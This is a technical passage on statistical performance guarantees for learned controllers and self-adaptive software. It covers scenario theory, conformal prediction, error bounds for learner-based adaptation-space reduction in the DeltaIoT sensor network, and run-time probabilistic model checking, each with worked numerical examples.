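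*BACC* records latency at a proxy next to the service, so its figures exclude network delay between the service and the customer. A run that times out produces no latency figure, and the operator should count it as a failure, because leaving it out would make the results look better than they were. Many papers on learned controllers instead measure the advantage over some other controller. Rossi's autoscaler led a threshold controller by 965 units, but the lead shrank to 23 when Khilji and colleagues replaced the threshold controller with an equivalent of the standard Kubernetes autoscaler. Neither figure measures how often the service would miss its SLO.

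### Scenario theory: a bound from the worst run

The zero-failure test needs a pass mark set in advance. Scenario theory, which comes from control engineering, lets the operator read the mark off the runs. In general, an engineer chooses d numbers, the decision variables, to minimise a cost, and each of n random runs adds a constraint that the choice must satisfy. Let ε be the risk that a new run violates the solution. For convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, the probability that the true risk exceeds ε is at most

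β = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of n.

For a performance bound, the only decision variable is the bound w. The engineer makes w as small as possible while keeping it at or above the result of every run, so w is the worst result observed. With d = 1, only the term for i = 0 remains, and β = (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting β = 0.05 gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure formula. The same reasoning applies in both cases. If a share ε of all possible runs would exceed some level, the worst of n runs stays below that level only if every one of them does, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

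Suppose the worst of 300 simulated months had 31 violated minutes. With ε = 0.01, β is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The operator can then state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of months would have more than 31 violated minutes under the simulated conditions. These are the two nested probabilities of the previous section, with 1 − ε replacing θ and β replacing δ. The 99% is the minimum probability that the next month stays within the bound, and the 95% accounts for the possibility that the 300 simulated months were unusually mild.

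More decision variables require more runs. If the operator used the same runs to tune ten parameters of the controller, certifying a risk of 0.1% would take about 15,700 runs instead of 2,995. That figure holds only if the tuning problem is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, although researchers have extended scenario theory to some non-convex problems.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists scenario bounds among the statistical guarantees that engineers can derive from data. The survey's other two groups rely on some knowledge of the system, such as a limit on how sharply its response can change, or the fact that increasing an input never lowers the output. Such knowledge can support conclusions about situations that no run has sampled.

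### Three adaptive systems under test

Mandrioli and Maggio introduced scenario theory to the testing of self-adaptive software. In an extended version of their paper with the same title (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021), they applied it to three systems and compared it with two standard statistical methods, Monte Carlo sampling and extreme value theory. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the average from repeated random runs. Extreme value theory fits a special family of distributions to the largest results and extrapolates from them.

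The Tele-Assistance Service is a simulated health service for chronically ill patients. It passes each request to one of several providers, any of which may fail, and its adaptation layer favours providers that have succeeded recently. Mandrioli and Maggio measured the average number of attempts per request in each of 500 random runs. The highest average was 2.081. From this they could state with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of runs have an average no higher than 2.081. With 250 runs the highest average was the same, but the confidence fell to 99.36%.

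The worst result in the first 225 runs was 1.848, and run 226 then produced 2.081. A tester who stopped after 225 runs would have reported, with 98.9% confidence, that at least 98% of runs give a result no higher than 1.848. Run 226 would not have contradicted this report, because up to 2% of runs could still be worse.

Extreme value theory gave less stable estimates. The estimated probability of needing more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92% when the fit used the 100 largest results and 0.37% when it used the largest 25, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. The Monte Carlo estimate of the average settled at about 1.45 attempts after only 25 runs. Mandrioli and Maggio object that Monte Carlo sampling cannot, in general, give a confidence level for such an estimate. This is true of the version they used, which relies on the average approaching a normal distribution. For quantities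 with known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence level for any number of runs, but it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Using it to certify a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million runs without a failure.

The second system, a video encoder, adjusts its settings after every frame to keep the picture similar to the original and the file small. Mandrioli and Maggio ran four strategies on 160 sports videos from YouTube. One of them, the greedy strategy, is a simple form of reinforcement learning that uses the best settings found so far 80% of the time and random settings otherwise.

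| Strategy | Worst similarity error | Worst size error (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.325 | 82,488 |
| Model predictive control | 0.457 | 8,718 |
| Integral control | 0.169 | 992,342 |
| Greedy learner | 0.178 | 35,191 |

For each figure, at most 3% of similar videos would be worse, with 99.2% confidence. Mandrioli and Maggio also state a tighter bound of 1% with 96% confidence (ε = 0.01, β = 0.04), but their formula gives only 80% confidence in that bound for 160 videos. The 96% confidence applies to a bound of 2%. Extreme value theory could not be used to rank integral control and the greedy learner on similarity, because the order changed with the share of results used. With the largest 30% of results, integral control was more likely to exceed its worst observed error (0.32% against 0.20%), but with the largest 10% it was less likely (0.18% against 0.35%).

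Testing under incomplete conditions can also understate a learner's worst error. Suppose the tester had left out all the 1080P videos because the sample contained both higher and lower resolutions. The greedy learner's worst size error would have been 25,153 bytes. With the 1080P videos included, it was 40% higher.

The third system chooses routes for 800 to 1,200 simulated cars. Mandrioli and Maggio decided in advance on ε = 0.03 and 99.99% confidence, which requires 300 runs. Trips took 3.022 times as long as on empty roads in the worst run with adaptation, and 3.057 times as long in the worst run without it. They conclude that the adaptation makes no relevant difference, but these two bounds only weakly support that conclusion. Each is only an upper limit for 97% of runs, and two controllers can have similar limits but quite different averages. The bounds also apply only to the one road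 map used in every test.

### Conformal prediction for a latency forecast

A controller often needs a bound for the next five minutes rather than for a whole run. *Conformal prediction* turns any forecast into such a bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the common "split" version, which trains on one part of the data and calibrates on another. Suppose the web service forecasts its latency for each five-minute interval and needs an upper bound that holds 99% of the time.

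1. Train the forecaster on one part of the log.
2. For each of K other intervals, compute the error, meaning measured latency minus forecast. With K = 199, there are 199 errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank 0.99 × (K + 1), rounded up. Here this is the 198th smallest. Suppose it is 45 milliseconds.
4. Add it to each new forecast. If the forecast is 140 milliseconds, the upper bound is 185, which is below the target of 200.

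The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 200 errors, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it is among the 198 smallest with probability at least 198/200, or 99%. The bound holds 99% of the time even if the forecaster is bad, though large errors then make the bound too high to be useful.

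For a 99.9% bound, the required rank is 0.999 × (K + 1), rounded up. A list of K errors contains this rank only if K is at least 0.999/0.001 = 999. With 998 errors, the required rank would still be 999, so the only upper bound with the guarantee would be infinity. Collecting 999 errors at one every five minutes takes about three and a half days.

*Uncertainty-Aware Resource Orchestration for Agentic AI Systems* (Shokrnezhad and Taleb, 2026) describes an algorithm that reserves computing power and bandwidth for AI agents, whose needs become known only as they work. If there are too few past tasks to support the requested coverage level, or if the bound on a task's needs exceeds the machine's capacity, the algorithm returns "infeasible" and reserves nothing. Cutting the bound down to the capacity would void the guarantee. For example, a web service that needs 23 servers for a 99.9% bound but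 has only 20 cannot claim 99.9%. In simulations, only this algorithm and a method based on Chebyshev's inequality met every coverage target, and the Chebyshev method reserved roughly twice as much excess.

*BACC* allows an accepted risk as low as 0.1% per decision, which requires 99.9% coverage. Its 12-hour history holds only about 144 errors, and the largest of these guarantees coverage of only 144/145, or 99.3%. When the history is too short for the accepted risk, *BACC* uses the largest error anyway. This keeps the autoscaler running, but the bound no longer has the stated probability. Its developers write that their estimates "do not guarantee compliance for every workload".

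### Average coverage and the case at hand

The 99.9% in a conformal bound is an average over both the calibration data and the new cases. An operator calibrates once and then uses the result for months, so the coverage of that particular calibration matters more than the average. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of this coverage for continuous errors. With 999 errors, the actual coverage falls below 99.9% for 37% of the possible calibration sets. The operator needs 2,995 errors, the same number as in the zero-failure test, to be 95% confident that the coverage is at least 99.9%. The bound is the largest error in both cases.

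Refusing some cases can also lower the coverage of the rest. Shokrnezhad and Taleb's algorithm accepts a task only when the task's bound fits the machine. A bound that is too low is more likely to fit, so accepted tasks can exceed their reservations more often than the average across all tasks.

Coverage is also an average over new cases, so a bound can achieve it and still fail repeatedly in one kind of case. Suppose 1% of intervals fall in the nine o'clock rush. A 99% bound could hold in every quiet interval, fail in every rush interval, and still have exactly the promised coverage. The service would exceed the bound in 86 intervals a month, all of them when the most customers are waiting. Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee the coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

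An operator can calibrate the bound separately for rush hours, which guarantees coverage within that group. For a 99.9% bound, the operator then needs 999 errors from rush hours alone. If only the first interval after nine o'clock counts, collecting them takes 999 days, or more than two and a half years. The operator can also let the width of the bound vary with the input. In *conformalised quantile regression*, a model first estimates a range for each input, and calibration then widens or narrows all ranges by the same amount. This usually gives wider bounds in volatile periods, but the guarantee still holds only on average across inputs.

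### When the controller acts on its forecast

Calibration on old logs assumes that new errors will resemble the old ones, but a controller that uses the bound can make them differ. Suppose the service collected its 199 errors while running eight servers. The new controller removes two servers because an upper bound of 185 milliseconds leaves some margin. Each of the remaining six runs closer to its limit, where a small rise in traffic causes a large rise in latency. Errors of 90 milliseconds may now be common, although the calibration data contained hardly any above 45. The new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank, so the proof does not apply.

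Successful actions distort the data too. If the forecast is 250 milliseconds and the controller adds servers in response, the measured latency may be 120 milliseconds. The log then records an error of −130, as if the forecast had been far too high. After enough such entries, the bound drops, and the controller no longer adds servers early enough.

One way around this is to forecast something that the controller barely affects. *BACC* calibrates its forecast of demand, then uses load tests of how often a server violates the SLO at each load to convert demand into a number of servers. Adding a server does not change how many customers arrive, although slow responses may cause some to resend requests. The guarantee then covers demand, while inferring latency from demand depends on whether the load tests still describe the service. *BACC* also needs future errors in its demand forecasts to resemble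 recent ones, and acknowledges that real traffic changes. Conformal methods for drifting data exist, but their guarantees are weaker or require a limit on the drift.

The other way is to treat a complete run as one data point, as Lindemann and colleagues do with the performance of a robot under a finished controller. All feedback between controller and system then happens within a run, and separate runs remain exchangeable if the policy starts each one in the same form. Mandrioli and Maggio note that consecutive tests on a live system may affect each other, and that a delay between them can help. This method again requires many runs. For example, a 99.9% bound on the number of violated minutes in a month needs at least 999 month-long runs.

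### Confidence estimates from inside a network

Some recent autoscalers rely on their neural network's own confidence instead of calibrating against past errors. *SLO-Scaler* uses *Monte Carlo dropout*, which means it runs its forecasting network 30 times on the same input and switches off a random tenth of the network's units each time. It estimates the probability of a violation as the share of runs that predict latency above the SLO, and computes a 90% interval around that estimate. It adds capacity in proportion to the forecast if the whole interval lies above 0.6, adds one copy of the service if the interval is inconclusive, and removes one copy if the interval stays below 0.2 three times in a row.

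The confidence estimates helped in tests. Without them, the rate of SLO violations under bursty traffic rose from 6.7% to 8.5%, and the number of scaling events from 36 to 61. But the interval has no proved relation to how often violations occur. If none of the 30 passes predicts a violation, the interval's upper end is 1 − 0.05^(1/31), or 9.2%, close to the zero-failure limit for 30 runs. But the passes sample the network's random switches, not traffic. With 3,000 passes, the upper end would fall to 0.1% without any new observations of the service. If the network has never seen a certain kind of burst, all 3,000 passes may be wrong together. *SLO-Scaler* warns that the technique may underestimate the total uncertainty when conditions change.

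A learned controller can exceed its limit far more often than its stated confidence implies. *BACC* tests its own rebuilt version of OptScaler, an autoscaler that assumes normally distributed errors and is designed to keep processor use below a limit with a chosen confidence. On the most bursty trace tested, processor use exceeded the limit in 15.1% of minutes at 95% confidence and in 13.7% at 99%.

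Engineers can use a network's confidence estimates and still obtain a proof. Lindemann and colleagues describe a conformal score that divides each forecast error by the network's own estimate of its likely size, so the bound widens when that estimate is large. Poor estimates make the bounds too wide or too narrow, but their average coverage still holds as long as the data are exchangeable. Calibration needs data that *SLO-Scaler* does not currently set aside. Its developers trained the network on four hours of traffic, and another four hours would supply 48 forecast errors, one every five minutes, which is enough for an upper bound with 97.9% coverage.

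## Error bounds when a learner narrows the choices that are verified

A calibrated forecast bounds one number, such as latency over the next five minutes. Many managing systems must compare thousands of configurations in every cycle, and a verifier can rarely analyse a model of each one in time. In *adaptation-space reduction*, a learner selects the options that the verifier examines.

### Predict, cut, verify

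The usual test case is DeltaIoT, a network of battery-powered sensors on the campus of KU Leuven in Belgium. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated version with 37 sensors, which relay packets to a central gateway. Some sensors can send to more than one neighbour, and the managing system sets the share of packets each neighbour receives. The possible combinations of shares give 4,096 adaptation options. Interference and traffic keep changing, so the option that loses the fewest packets in one cycle may do badly in the next.

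A managing system that minimises packet loss can work in three steps:

1. A regressor, meaning a learned formula that outputs a number, predicts the packet loss of all 4,096 options.
2. A cut-off keeps the options with the lowest predictions.
3. A statistical model checker estimates the packet loss of each remaining option from repeated simulations, and the planner picks the option with the lowest estimate.

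Judging from the figures of Weyns and colleagues, verifying every option takes about 11 minutes per cycle. Their learner reduced this to 37 seconds.

If the regressor overestimates the packet loss of the best option, or of every option that meets a threshold, narrowing the choices removes those options before the verifier can check them, and no later step restores them.

In *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021) proved a bound on how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. Their theorem covers linear regression used with a statistical model checker, where the goal is to minimise one quantity.

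### From training error to future error

The regressor's *empirical risk* is its mean squared error on the training data. If its predictions are off by 3, 4 and 5 percentage points on three examples, the empirical risk is (9 + 16 + 25)/3 = 16.7, and the square root, 4.1 points, is a typical error. The *expected risk* r is the mean squared error over all the cases the regressor could encounter. Nobody can measure it directly, so the proof must bound its distance from the empirical risk.

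That distance depends on how flexible the learner is. A very flexible learner can memorise its training data and still predict poorly on new data. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* d measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the learner can divide into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three points in a plane that don't lie on one line, but not for any set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. Linear functions of n inputs have VC dimension n + 1, so the DeltaIoT regressor, with 85 inputs, has d = 86.

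A standard result of learning theory then applies to m independent training examples, provided that m is larger than d. With probability at least 1 − η, the expected risk differs from the empirical risk by at most

δ = (b − a) √ν, where ν = [d (ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / m

Here a and b are the smallest and largest possible squared errors. Packet loss lies between 0 and 100%, so a = 0 and b = 10,000.

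The training data contain errors too, because the packet losses used as targets are the verifier's estimates. Each estimate is within κ of the true value with probability 1 − α, where κ is 1 percentage point and α is 0.1 in DeltaIoT. An error of κ in a target changes the squared error by roughly 2κ times the prediction error, which cannot exceed the largest possible packet loss, U = 100. Gheibi and colleagues therefore replace δ with δ′ = δ + 2Uκ and write r′ for the empirical risk measured against these estimates.

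### The chance that a good option survives the cut

An option is *feasible* if its true packet loss is within √r of the lowest among all options. If the learner keeps at least one feasible option, the best option it keeps has a true packet loss at most √r above that minimum.

Let B be the packet loss of the best option and C the cut-off. The proof assumes that each prediction falls anywhere within √r of the true value with equal probability. The worst feasible option has a true value of B + √r, so its prediction lies between B and B + 2√r. The share of this range below the cut-off is

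p = (C − B) / (2√r)

With n feasible options whose errors are independent, at least one survives with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the paper's example, the typical error is 5 points, the best option is at 7%, the cut-off is 10% and there are 25 feasible options. This makes p = 0.3, so the probability that at least one feasible option survives is 1 − 0.7²⁵, or more than 0.999. The paper gives about 0.99. Lowering the cut-off to 8% reduces p to 0.1 and the probability to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93, although the paper gives 0.96.

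### The combined bound and the DeltaIoT test

Putting the steps together, the chosen option is worse than the best by at most

√(r′ + δ′) + κ

with probability at least (1 − η)(1 − α)²(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). The factor 1 − η covers the training sample, and the last factor covers survival. The verifier's confidence appears twice because its estimates serve first as training targets and later as the basis for the choice. The paper prints the bound in more than one form, with the square root covering different terms. In the form above the units agree, since r′ and δ′ are in squared percentage points and κ is in percentage points.

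Gheibi and colleagues tested the theorem on a DeltaIoT scenario with 4,096 options over 200 cycles. The system trained the regressor during the first 30 cycles without reducing the set of options. From cycle 31, it kept only the options whose predictions fell in the lowest quarter of the range between the minimum and the median prediction. The chosen option was between 0 and 10.4 percentage points worse than the best one, and 2.1 points worse on average. They report that these errors comply with the bound.

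The paper plots the bound but does not state its value in the text. The following calculation is therefore not theirs, although it uses their settings. It sets η to 0.05 and counts every option in the 30 training cycles as an independent example, so m = 30 × 4,096 = 122,880. Then:

- ν = 0.0063, so δ = 10,000 × √0.0063 = 794
- δ′ = 794 + 2 × 100 × 1 = 994
- even with no training error at all (r′ = 0), the bound is √994 + 1 = 32.5 percentage points
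- the confidence is at most 0.95 × 0.9² = 77%, before the survival factor reduces it further

In a later test by Weyns and colleagues, an exhaustive search on a network of this size achieved a median packet loss of 6.3%. With a bound of 32.5 percentage points, the reduced search could choose an option that loses almost 39% of packets. The measured errors fall within the bound, but so would those of a much worse regressor.

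The bound falls slowly as training data increase. With 3,000 training cycles instead of 30, it is still 18.3 points, and with unlimited data it is 15.1, because the term 2Uκ remains. That term is larger than it needs to be. If every target is within κ of the truth, the square root of the mean squared error can change by at most κ. This fact reduces the bound with unlimited data and no training error from 15.1 points to 2. With the actual 30 cycles, the bound falls only to 29.2, since most of it comes from δ. Gheibi and colleagues suggest that Rademacher complexity, another measure of a learner's flexibility, might give a tighter bound.

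### Premises that DeltaIoT strains

All 4,096 options in a cycle share the same interference and traffic, so they are not independent examples. Training covers every option, so the randomness comes mainly from the conditions, and the regressor was trained on only 30 cycles. If each cycle counts as one example, m is 30 and d is 86. The learning-theory result requires m to be larger than d, so it gives no bound. Consecutive cycles also resemble one another, and conditions can change permanently after training. Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, treat such changes as a particularly important challenge for these systems.

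The value of d is also open to question. The learning-theory result uses the VC dimension of the squared errors, whereas 86 is the VC dimension of the linear functions themselves. The VC dimension of the squared errors can be larger, which would widen the bound. For a predictor that always outputs the same constant, for example, it is 2 rather than 1.

The survival step depends even more on errors being independent across options. If the 25 good options all send packets over one link, and the regressor overestimates the losses on that link, their errors rise together and the cut may remove all 25. With fully shared errors and a cut-off of 8%, the formula guarantees a survival probability of only 10%, not 93%. The DeltaIoT test is partly protected because its cut-off depends on the predictions. An equal overestimate on all 4,096 options would raise the minimum, the median and the cut-off by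 the same amount, so the same options would survive, but an overestimate that affects only the good options would still remove them.

The proof also uses an average error to draw a conclusion about a few selected options. A regressor that predicts 99% of options perfectly and overestimates the other 1% by 50 points has a typical error of √(0.01 × 2,500) = 5 points, the same as in the paper's example. One per cent of 4,096 options is about 41, enough to include all 25 good ones. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove more generally that a *surrogate* (a learned model that stands in for an expensive evaluation) can explain almost all the variation in quality and still rank a worst possible candidate first.

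Selection also makes the lowest prediction misleading. B is unknown, so Gheibi and colleagues estimate it by the lowest prediction among all options, but the regressor is likely to have underestimated the loss of the option with that prediction. Ma and Zhao show that if the errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the expected underestimate can grow in proportion to σ√(ln N) for N candidates. For σ = 5 and N = 4,096, their upper limit is 28.8 points, and in some cases the underestimate is at least 11. If the true best is 7% but the lowest prediction is 3%, a cut-off of 8% appears to give p = 0.5 when the correct value is 0.1.

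Engineers have seen the same effect in hardware design. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) uses a surrogate to search for the best layer thicknesses in power-electronics modules. With one search algorithm, 82.3% of the selected designs had at least one layer thickness within 1% of a permitted limit, where the training data were sparsest. The paper attributes this pattern to the search's tendency to favour designs on which the surrogate errs.

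Finally, the theorem applies the verifier's confidence level only once, to the whole final choice. If 20 options remain and each estimate has an independent 90% chance of being within κ, the chance that all 20 are accurate is only 12%. By Boole's inequality, 99.5% confidence in each estimate ensures at least 90% confidence in all 20, but this doubles the number of simulations under a standard formula.

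### Threshold goals

The theorem does not cover an SLA's latency target, because it is a threshold and not a quantity to minimise. Gheibi and colleagues leave thresholds to future work. Even if the theorem covered them, its bound would seldom be tight enough to show that the chosen option meets a threshold. If the limit on packet loss is 10% and the best option loses 5%, a chosen option within 32.5 points of the best could lose 37.5%.

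When the goal is to meet a threshold, the harm from discarding good options is less likely to go unnoticed. The verifier checks every remaining option, so verification shows whether any of them meets the threshold. If none does, the managing system can verify some of the discarded options or switch to a safe fallback. When the goal is to minimise a quantity, verifying the remaining options doesn't show whether the learner discarded a much better one.

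Ma and Zhao turn this difference into a general rule for surrogates. Predictions may decide what to examine next, but every certified conclusion must rest on true evaluations. Under this rule, a bad surrogate wastes evaluations without making a certificate false. The rule-list system of Arya and colleagues works similarly. It first checks whether its current rule list meets the requirements in the new conditions, then tries the others in its library, and has the language model generate a new list only if all of them fail. A poor language model can leave the system without an acceptable list, but the check still rejects any list that does not meet the requirements.

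Certifying that an option is the *best* takes more computation. For a fixed list of candidates with no shared structure, Ma and Zhao prove that each candidate needs its own true evaluation, however good the surrogate is. DeltaIoT's options do share structure, since many use the same links, so fewer evaluations might be enough, but Ma and Zhao leave that case open.

### Measured results since the theorem

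DLASeR+, the learner of Weyns and colleagues, replaces linear regression with a deep neural network and handles several goals at once. It keeps the options it predicts will meet the thresholds, then ranks them by the quantity to minimise. The verifier checks them in that order until one meets all the thresholds. In one experiment on the 4,096-option network, the goals were packet loss below 10%, latency below 5% of the network's cycle time, and the lowest possible energy use. The system verified about 20 options per cycle before choosing one. Median energy use was 66.18 coulombs, compared with 66.15 for an exhaustive search.

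This small loss is surprising because the network's energy ranking correlated poorly with the true one (0.22, where 1 is a perfect match). Weyns and colleagues note that poor rankings do not necessarily lead to worse results. One possible reason is that many options used almost the same amount of energy, in which case the small loss would not carry over to a system whose options differ more.

The experiment gives little information about SLA compliance, because Weyns and colleagues count a threshold as met if the *median* over 230 cycles is below it. The system may miss the threshold in almost half the cycles and still pass. By the same standard, the web service could miss its threshold for nearly 21,600 minutes a month, about 500 times its budget. In some cycles no option met the thresholds, so even a perfect learner would have failed in those cycles.

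Quin, Weyns and Gheibi returned to simpler learners in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023). They cut decision time by more than 90% on DeltaIoT-style networks and a service-based system, with a negligible effect on the goals. They too measured that effect, by comparing average results with and without learning, and did not prove a bound on it.

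### Bounds from the whole procedure

An operator can avoid relying on most of the theorem's premises by testing the regressor, the cut and the verifier together, as Ma and Zhao recommend. They let the surrogate select as it would in use, then compare its selection with true evaluations.

The DeltaIoT experiment already contains such data. If cycles 31 to 200 count as 170 independent runs, the worst-run formula from scenario theory gives 95% confidence that at most 1.7% of cycles have an error above 10.4 points. This is a much stronger guarantee than 32.5 points at 77% confidence or less. It still requires the usual assumptions for a test record, including independent runs, but it doesn't require a VC dimension or any assumption about how errors vary between options.

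Checking a small random sample of discarded options in each cycle can take as many verifications as checking them all, if the aim is to show that the learner rarely discards a much better option. DLASeR+ verifies a random 5% of the options in every cycle to keep its training data varied. If one discarded option is far better than the chosen one, the sample finds it in only one cycle out of 20. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of cycles contain such an option, the operator needs 1,197 cycles in which the sample finds none, or about 245,000 verifications. Full verification needs 59 cycles without such an option, or 242,000 verifications. Ma and Zhao prove a similar limit for candidates drawn at random. In the worst case, the work required for any audit grows in proportion to the number of candidates from which the surrogate selects. Their certificates also become invalid when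 the surrogate is retrained, and DLASeR+ retrains in every cycle.

Conformal prediction can set the cut-off. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses it to remove unlikely answers from a language model's multiple-choice questions while keeping the correct answer with a chosen probability. For DeltaIoT, the operator could verify every option in 99 calibration cycles and record the best option's rank under the regressor. If the best option ranked in the top 400 in 95 of those cycles, then verifying the top 400 in a new cycle would include the best option with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires that the regressor stay fixed and the cycles be exchangeable. At 11 minutes per cycle, the calibration takes about 18 hours of computing. With only 30 calibration cycles, any guarantee above 96.8% requires keeping all 4,096 options.

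The same calculation works for thresholds. The operator records the rank of the first *compliant* option, using only cycles that have one. The guarantee then bounds the probability that the filter removes every compliant option when at least one exists. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) also calibrates separately on points that truly satisfy a constraint. Some systems filter in several stages, starting with a predictor that needs less computation than the later ones. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) proves that removing options early can preserve the promised coverage if the method corrects for multiple testing.

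A guarantee on the average number of compliant options that remain is weaker. In *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) construct shortlists that contain a chosen number of qualified candidates on average over all possible pools. They also show that even a classifier with perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce a poor shortlist for a particular pool. An average of three compliant options per cycle could mean 30 in one cycle out of ten and none in the other nine. If the options complied independently, an average of three would limit the chance of a shortlist with no compliant options to 5%, but DeltaIoT's options don't comply independently because they share the same conditions.

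Choosing among several cut-offs on the same data weakens a guarantee, just as choosing among several tested controllers does. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) splits the data so that the search does not weaken the guarantee. It uses one part to find and order promising settings, and the other to test them in that order. The operator could use this method to choose a cut-off that keeps both the verification time and the risk of losing every good option low. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies the method to locating sounds, notes that some ordered tests lose power when there are many possible settings with no clear structure among them. A single cut-off is an easy case, because raising it never removes an option kept at a lower one.

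## Checking each adaptation against a probabilistic model before it is applied

Whatever method narrows the options, the verifier decides which one the system may adopt. Run-time probabilistic model checking bases this decision on a probabilistic model of the software and its environment. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, summarise the idea in a formula:

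S, D ⊨ R

S is a specification of the software, D is a set of assumptions about its environment, and R is the requirements. The formula means that R follows from S and D together. Monitoring updates D while the system runs. If R no longer follows, the planner looks for a different S that satisfies R under the updated assumptions.

### From measurements to a decision

Suppose every request to the web service needs a login check from an outside provider. The primary provider succeeds on 98% of calls and a backup on 95%. The operator requires at least 99.85% of requests to pass the login check, and the controller proposes trying the primary first and the backup if the primary fails. The managing system then takes four steps:

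1. Build the model from current observations. It has four states (calling the primary, calling the backup, success and failure), and the monitor supplies the probabilities of moving between them.
2. State the property. In the notation introduced earlier, it is P≥0.9985[F success].
3. Compute the probability: 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.999.
4. Compare it with the threshold. The option passes. Using the primary alone gives 0.98, so the system would reject that option.

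Realistic models can have millions of states and contain loops, such as retries. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm therefore solve a system of equations that covers all paths, including those too rare to appear in a simulation.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs instead. If one in a thousand requests fails, it would need about 17,000 simulated requests to show with 95% confidence that the login option meets its threshold. Simulation also works for models too large to store. But a simulator needs a rule for every choice the model leaves open, whereas a model checker can compute the result for the least favourable choices.

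Much of the calculation can happen before the system runs. The formula p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ gives the login probability for any success rates p₁ and p₂, so the managing system only has to insert new measurements. Calinescu and colleagues describe a medical-assistance system that analyses patient data and raises an alarm after 12% of successful analyses. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, this is 0.0048, below the limit of 0.005. If the measured value of x rises to 0.042, the result is 0.00503, which exceeds the limit, so the system has to find another alarm provider.

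### Probabilities estimated from data

The monitor can only estimate probabilities from observed calls. If the primary's 98% success rate came from 490 successes in 500 calls, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.964 to 0.989. At the lower end, requests succeed with probability 0.964 + 0.036 × 0.95 = 0.9982, which fails the requirement. At the upper end, they succeed with probability 0.9995, which meets it. The data therefore do not show whether the option meets the requirement, and a cautious system would reject it or collect more data. At the same success rate, about 1,150 calls would raise the lower end above 0.97, the lowest value that meets the requirement.

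This still treats the backup's 95% as exact. If that figure also came from 500 calls, its interval starts at about 0.927, and combining the two lower bounds gives 0.9974. Boole's inequality then guarantees only 90% confidence that both intervals contain the true values.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) automates this calculation with a tool called VERACITY. The tool computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability, derives a formula for the property, and combines them into an interval for the result. In the paper's example, a web server's success probability must be at least 0.92. With few observations, the 99% interval might be 0.76 to 0.98, which is too wide to decide whether the server meets the requirement. VERACITY then runs more tests on individual components, choosing them by how strongly they affect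 the result and how much each test costs. In the login example, an error of one percentage point in the primary's success rate changes the result by 0.0005, while the same error in the backup's rate changes it by only 0.0002. If the tests cost the same, it is usually better to run the extra ones on the primary.

Each interval can also be wrong by chance. If the lower end is too high in 2.5% of cases, this affects an average of 216 of the 8,640 decisions in a month, though not every such error leads to a wrong acceptance.

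Bayesian learning combines the data with earlier knowledge. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard update, which for k successes in n calls amounts to

new estimate = (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

where p₀ is the prior guess and n₀ is the number of observations that the guess counts for. Suppose the operator starts with p₀ = 0.99 and n₀ = 1,000, but the primary has deteriorated and succeeds in only 480 of the next 500 calls. The new estimate is 0.98, and the login option passes with 0.999. The recent calls alone give 0.96 for the primary and 0.998 for the option, which fails. With n₀ = 50, the estimate falls to 0.963, and the system rejects the option.

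Experts seldom know such probabilities for individual steps, so Gerasimou and Zhao ask them about the system as a whole. For a fruit-picking robot, an expert might report that 200 earlier missions averaged a success probability of 0.8 and a duration of 4.75 seconds. A search then finds distributions for the unknown step probabilities that reproduce these figures, and the model checker uses these distributions to predict something nobody recorded, such as energy use. In a controlled test, the mean predictions were within 0.004 of the correct values, but those values came from the same model, so the test doesn't show that the model fits a real robot.

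A range can replace the single estimate. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) learn ranges for how often events occur, including singular events such as a catastrophic failure. They use these to compute ranges for the duration and success probability of an underwater repair mission. Such ranges depend on a prior, so their stated probability is not the same as the confidence 1 − δ in the earlier template, which requires no prior.

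### Q-learning with a model checker as a veto

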